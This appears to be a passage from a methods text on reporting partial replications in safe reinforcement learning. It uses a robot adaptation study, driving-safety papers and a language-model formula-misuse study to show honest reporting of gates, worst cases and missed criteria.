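The crossed experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes one thing at a time. But it involves only two robots, one of which the team picked because it had failed. It also can't show which property of the buffer mattered. The 9 trips through the passage are a plausible explanation, but the buffers differ in many other ways.

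Robot 4 belongs in the count even if the team feels it was not a fair test, because collecting the buffer is part of the recipe and a future user would sometimes get a poor buffer too. If the team dropped every failure it could explain, the result would be three passes out of three. Daneshmand and colleagues kept every seed in their results and counted runs that never reached the target reward as unsolved.

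Training more robots until a fourth one passes is no better. Even if only half of all robots would pass, three more attempts would produce at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The team can train more robots to estimate the pass rate, but it has to count all of them and can't use them to change the original verdict.

To test the buffer explanation, the team needs new base policies and a prediction written down in advance. It could collect two equal-sized buffers with each new policy, one in the usual way and one with extra episodes that start near narrow passages, and adapt the policy separately with each. The team would predict that the policy adapted with the second buffer has a lower cost.

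Poor buffers may be uncommon, however. If only one robot in five has one, a group of five new robots could easily include none, and the extra episodes might then make no difference. The team can avoid this by deliberately making a poor buffer, removing most of the passage trips from a good one. For comparison, it removes the same number of other transitions from a copy of the original buffer. If the explanation is right, only the robot adapted without most of the passage trips should stay over budget.

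For robot 3, the team would stop each new adaptation when D reaches 0.06 and compare the results with those from the usual number of updates. If either change works, the team has a revised recipe, but it has to set gates again and test another group of base policies before claiming that the recipe produces safe robots.

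## Reporting a partial replication

The robot team concluded that the replication was partial and has a likely explanation for each of the two failures. Many readers will see only the abstract and perhaps one table, so these should make clear that the adaptation lowered cost on every robot but the study still missed its own criterion.

### What to report

The main table should include every base policy the team trained, even the one it set aside, and the result of every gate:

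| Base policy | Cost before | Cost after control | Cost after adaptation | Return kept | Eligibility | Safety | Task | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 55 | 21 | 94% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 63 | 61 | 24 | 91% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | 23 | 83% | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| 4 | 66 | 63 | 37 | 93% | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 24 | 92% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
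| Set aside | 28 | – | – | – | **Fail** | – | – | – |
| Original, not counted | 60 | Not run | 22 | 92% | – | – | – | – |

Each cost is a mean over 100 episodes, with a standard error of about 3. The team should also give the number of runs at each stage: six new base policies, five adaptations and five control adaptations. Readers could not tell from "ten adaptation runs" alone how many separate robots there were.

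The original robot has its own row because the team tuned the method on it. If the team counted it as a pass, they could report four passes, and a hurried reader might think the study had met its requirement of four. Chen and colleagues likewise gave the average for their two fresh seeds alone.

If the team excludes a run, it should show what difference the exclusion makes. For example, Tetteh and Fleming print the results of the race-car run that had saved only its untrained network, explain the fault and leave the run out of the group's average. Including it would have raised the group's mean cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

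A report also needs to describe the control fully, because a different control can reverse the result. In one set of race-car evaluations, 8.0% of episodes with the image reward were catastrophes. The rate was 2.5% for two PPO-Lagrangian runs with matching settings and 18.3% for three runs with other settings. Tetteh and Fleming report both comparisons and conclude that neither is informative about safety.

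The report should also describe any departures from the plan, preferably giving results with and without the affected data. In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use physics formulas where they don't apply. They reworded three of their 72 problem templates partway through the study and based their main comparison on the other 69. They report that including the three would have increased the drop in accuracy by at most 4.7 points and changed no preregistered verdict.

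The robot team's later investigations go in a separate section labelled "exploratory". These are the extra episodes with robot 4, the buffer swap and the results from robot 3's halfway checkpoint.

### Three versions of the abstract sentence

This summary overstates the result: "The adaptation makes robots trained by this recipe safe, reducing cost by 34.8 per episode (95% interval 29.7 to 39.9) while preserving more than 90% of return."

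The numbers are correct, but the sentence doesn't mention that two robots failed a gate. It also omits the number of robots and the missed criterion, and it uses an interval for the average reduction to support a claim about every robot.

**Vague:** "The adaptation largely replicated on new base policies, with some variation between training seeds."

This wording is vague, though not clearly false. "Largely" could mean three out of five robots or nineteen out of twenty. "Some variation" could mean final costs between 21 and 24, or a final cost of 37 for one robot. The same words could even describe the spill task in RE-0, where one training seed produced a perfect policy and two produced no gain.

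An accurate report of a partial replication could read, "We trained six base policies, five of which were eligible. After adaptation, three of the five passed every check we had set in advance, but our criterion for replication required four. Cost fell on all five, but one policy averaged 37 against a budget of 25, and another kept only 83% of its return."

This version is longer because it gives the denominator, the outcome of the replication rule and the size of both failures. If the abstract has room for only about twenty words, the team could write: "Cost fell on all five eligible base policies, but only three passed every predeclared gate; our replication criterion required four."

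"The result failed to replicate" would be wrong in the other direction, because all five robots showed a useful reduction.

### When the worst robot matters more than the average

The robots needed different reductions to reach the budget, so the average reduction of 34.8 doesn't show whether each one reached it. Robot 3 started at 55 and needed a reduction of 30. Robot 4's reduction of 29 wasn't far below the average, but it started at 66 and needed 41, more than the adaptation achieved on any robot. The five robots needed an average reduction of 35.6, slightly more than the 34.8 achieved.

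Averaging the final costs also hides the problem. Robot 4 finished 12 over budget, while the other four finished under it by 4, 1, 2 and 1. The mean is only 0.8 over budget because their spare margin offsets most of robot 4's excess.

That offset makes sense if one company runs all five robots in a warehouse and pays for all the damage, but not if the robots go to five different hospitals, because low costs at the other four don't protect the patients near robot 4. The worst robot also matters more when the damage is irreversible or rises faster than the recorded cost.

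A user who can test each adapted robot for 100 episodes before deploying it would almost certainly reject robot 4, and would lose mainly the computing time spent on it. For that user, the share of robots that pass is more useful than the average or the worst case. A user who trains one robot and deploys it untested could unknowingly deploy one like robot 4.

Published results show why readers need the individual figures. In Tetteh and Fleming's hardest driving setting, the image reward reduced the average catastrophe rate, but on training seed 789 the rate rose from 14% to 40%. The two cars with that seed trained separately from scratch, so the rise doesn't show that the image reward damaged a particular car. The worst car trained with the image reward also did better than the worst car trained without it, with a catastrophe rate of 40% compared with 60%.

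On Medium, the same seed number determined whether the average catastrophe rate rose or fell. It rose from 26% to 28% over five seeds, but without seed 789 it would have fallen from 31% to 25%. Dropping the seed after seeing this would be cherry-picking, but readers will interpret the increase differently if they know that one of the five runs produced it than if they think every seed rose slightly.

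#### Does testing more robots make the worst case look worse?

The main objection to reporting the worst case is that it penalises thorough studies. Suppose a recipe's adapted costs are normally distributed with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 5. On average, the worst of five robots will have a cost of about 27.8, and the worst of twenty about 31.3. A team that tests twenty robots would seem to have a more dangerous method than a team that tests five, even though both use the same method.

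The number of failures also depends on how many robots a study tests. If 90% of robots pass, a study of five has a 41% chance of including at least one failure, and a study of twenty has an 88% chance.

The objection is correct when the studies differ in size. A reader can correct for the difference by repeatedly drawing five robots at random from the larger study and averaging the worst result from each draw. Comparing the share of robots over budget also avoids the problem.

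If the five robots tested in a study and the next one all come from the same recipe, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the next robot has a 1/6 chance of being worse than all five. After twenty robots, the chance is 1/21. The worst result in a larger study tends to be worse, but the next robot is less likely to do worse than that.

The team should report its worst robot's result with the number of robots tested and the standard error. Robot 4's cost stays at 37 in the table, although new episodes gave 36, because the gate used the original measurement.

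### Failure or lack of evidence?

The language-model study raises the same question about reporting, although it isn't about safety, and its missed criterion is harder to interpret than the robot team's. Ran and colleagues call each formula, together with the conditions in which it fails, a mechanism. For example, a straight-line approximation of carbon dioxide's warming effect works for a small increase in concentration but overestimates the warming when the concentration doubles.

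The experiment covered 17 mechanisms that the language model Qwen3-8B rarely solved and hadn't learned through reinforcement learning alone. Each mechanism was randomly assigned 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples before another round of reinforcement learning, and this was done for two seeds. The preregistered criterion was a gain of at least 30 percentage points from the examples, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. The gain was 61.3 points, with an interval from 38.5 to 82.9.

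The replication used a second model, Ministral 3 8B, and covered 12 mechanisms. The gain was 50.0 points, well above 30, but the interval ran from −20.0 to 94.4, so the result missed the criterion.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the small control group. Only three mechanisms had no examples, and the model still learned one of them with both seeds. With each mechanism counted once per seed, the model learned 15 of 18 with examples and 2 of 6 without.

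The second model's result did not meet the criterion, but it isn't evidence that the examples don't work. Its interval contains both zero and the first model's gain of 61.3. The two gains differ by about 11 points, with a standard error of roughly 31. Even if the second model's true gain had also been 61, an experiment this imprecise would have had only about an even chance of meeting the criterion. In the robot team's terms, "inconclusive" describes the result better than "not replicated".

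Ran and colleagues kept the control mechanism that the model learned without examples in the comparison, although excluding it would have made the result look cleaner. They had a plausible reason to exclude it, since the general warm-up training had already raised its success rate slightly above zero, but they gave that explanation separately.

Their main text states that the replication "fell short of the pre-registered criterion", and a supplementary table lists the outcome of every rule. The table adds a caveat even to a criterion that the study met, because the two training methods compared also differed in how they sampled problems.

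The abstract is less careful, giving the 61-point gain but not the second model's result. The only trained model it names is Qwen3.5-9B, although the gain came from Qwen3-8B on mechanisms chosen because they were hard. A better version would be: "Worked examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 61 points on 17 hard mechanisms; a smaller replication on Ministral 3 8B was inconclusive (50 points, 95% interval −20 to 94)."

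Another missed rule is easier to overlook because it has two parts. To show that a model misuses formulas, Ran and colleagues required accuracy on their own problems to drop by at least 20 points when the usual formula stopped applying. On textbook problems, changes that invalidated the formula also had to reduce accuracy by at least 15 points more than harmless changes of detail. The intervals for both effects had to exclude zero.

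Fifteen of 16 model configurations met the first part, but only one met both. For the other 15, the interval for the second part included zero. In a later test on new textbook problems, the pooled effect across configurations was 12.7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 21.3, so the effect is probably real, though perhaps smaller than the rule required. The abstract gives only the first comparison, as a drop of 13 to 57 points. The robot team would do something similar if it reported only that all five robots passed the attribution gate.

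### How one project's claims changed between June and September

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming presented the image signal in *Seeing Before Colliding* as a way to make a driving policy respond to danger before a collision. They were less confident in their September paper, subtitled *Safety Gains Without Anticipation*.

The two papers almost certainly describe one project. They have the same authors, the same name for the method and many identical race-car results. The September paper also includes the June paper's Easy and Medium driving figures as an "earlier evaluation". But its reference list omits the June paper, so a reader could mistake the two for separate studies or never learn that the later one withdraws claims from the earlier one.

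| Subject | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a collision | The danger score rises several steps ahead, shown on one episode | No score rises ahead, over 360 episodes |
| Effect of the warning term on race-car cost | 40.7 without it and 40.2 with it, a "small consistent improvement" | The same two costs, "no evidence" of an effect |
| Return on the race track | "Substantive" and within budget | 0.06 without the image bonus |
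| Catastrophes on MetaDrive Easy | 30% to 35% | 14.0% to 32.7% |
| Catastrophes on MetaDrive Medium | 41% to 26% | 26.0% to 28.0% |
| Catastrophes on MetaDrive Hard | 33% to 31% | 31.6% to 19.4% |

**Anticipation.** In September, Tetteh and Fleming compared steps shortly before a collision with other steps on the race track, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen step before a collision has a higher score than a randomly chosen step with no collision coming, and 0.5 is chance. All 96 AUCs, covering four signals and warning times from 1 to 40 steps, were between 0.149 and 0.497, so scores tended to be lower before a collision. Reversing the main confidence score didn't bring its AUC up to their threshold of 0.60 either.

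A flaw in the design would have prevented the method from using advance warning even if the danger scores had contained it. The rule that updates the penalty on cost receives only the average score over a long stretch of training, and an average doesn't preserve the order of events. In June, Tetteh and Fleming argued that the penalty rose noticeably faster with the warning term. In September, they found that the average penalties with and without the term never differed by more than 0.029, and that the direction of the difference varied between seeds.

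The race-car costs are 40.7 and 40.2 in both papers. With three runs in each group, a difference that small gives a one-sided p-value of 0.50, so the data never supported the word "consistent".

**Task performance.** The June paper's main claim was that only the full method kept a substantial return while staying within budget, whereas the other safe methods had a return near zero. The full method's reported return of 31.8 included the image-reward bonus. Without that bonus, its return was 0.06, about the same as for the matched PPO-Lagrangian cars. The June paper had attributed those cars' low catastrophe rate to a lack of forward progress, and the full method turned out to lack forward progress too.

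**Driving in traffic.** In June, Tetteh and Fleming described the Medium result as a test on held-out scenarios. They had noticed that MetaDrive could reuse training scenarios and reported fixing this by enlarging the pool to 10,000. The simulator selects a scenario by dividing the evaluation seed by the pool size and taking the remainder, so seeds 10,000 to 10,019 still selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training pool. The September paper also gives the earlier pool size as 100, which contradicts the June description.

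The later evaluation used new policies, more episodes and fixed traffic all at once, so nobody can tell which of these changes removed the improvement on Medium. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this.

The claimed benefit also moved from Medium in June to Hard in September. In June, they explained why the method should work on Medium, where merging cars give some warning, and fail on Hard, where other cars cut in too quickly. The September results show the opposite pattern, so that explanation no longer has support. The improvement on Hard is also less convincing because it is the only clear benefit in three MetaDrive settings, it was absent in June, and a second set of training runs came within 4 points of the PPO-Lagrangian rate.

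The later claims are much better supported, and the researchers deserve credit for testing their own central idea and publishing the result. Even so, the September abstract reports the improvement on Hard and calls the benefit "conditional", but readers need the rest of the paper to learn that the catastrophe rate more than doubled on Easy. A fuller sentence would be: "The catastrophe rate fell on Hard (31.6% to 19.4%), rose on Easy (14.0% to 32.7%) and showed no detectable change on Medium."

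### A checklist for readers

| What to check | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| How many base policies did the researchers train independently? | That many adaptations or episodes from one network show that the recipe works |
| Does the report account for every policy trained, including ineligible and broken runs? | That a pass rate among selected policies applies to all of them |
| Is the original policy outside the count? | That a success during development is a replication |
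| Can you see every gate for each policy? | That a good average means each policy is safe and does its task |
| Did the researchers fix the criteria before the runs and label later findings? | That a pattern they found by searching is a confirmed prediction |
| If a result missed its criterion, how wide is the interval? | That an imprecise result shows there is no effect |
| Does the task measure exclude bonuses added for training? | That a policy does its task when it only collects the bonus |
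| Does the abstract include the unfavourable results in the tables? | That the best setting or model is typical |
| Is there an earlier paper from the same project? | That two papers are independent confirmation, or that a withdrawn claim still stands |
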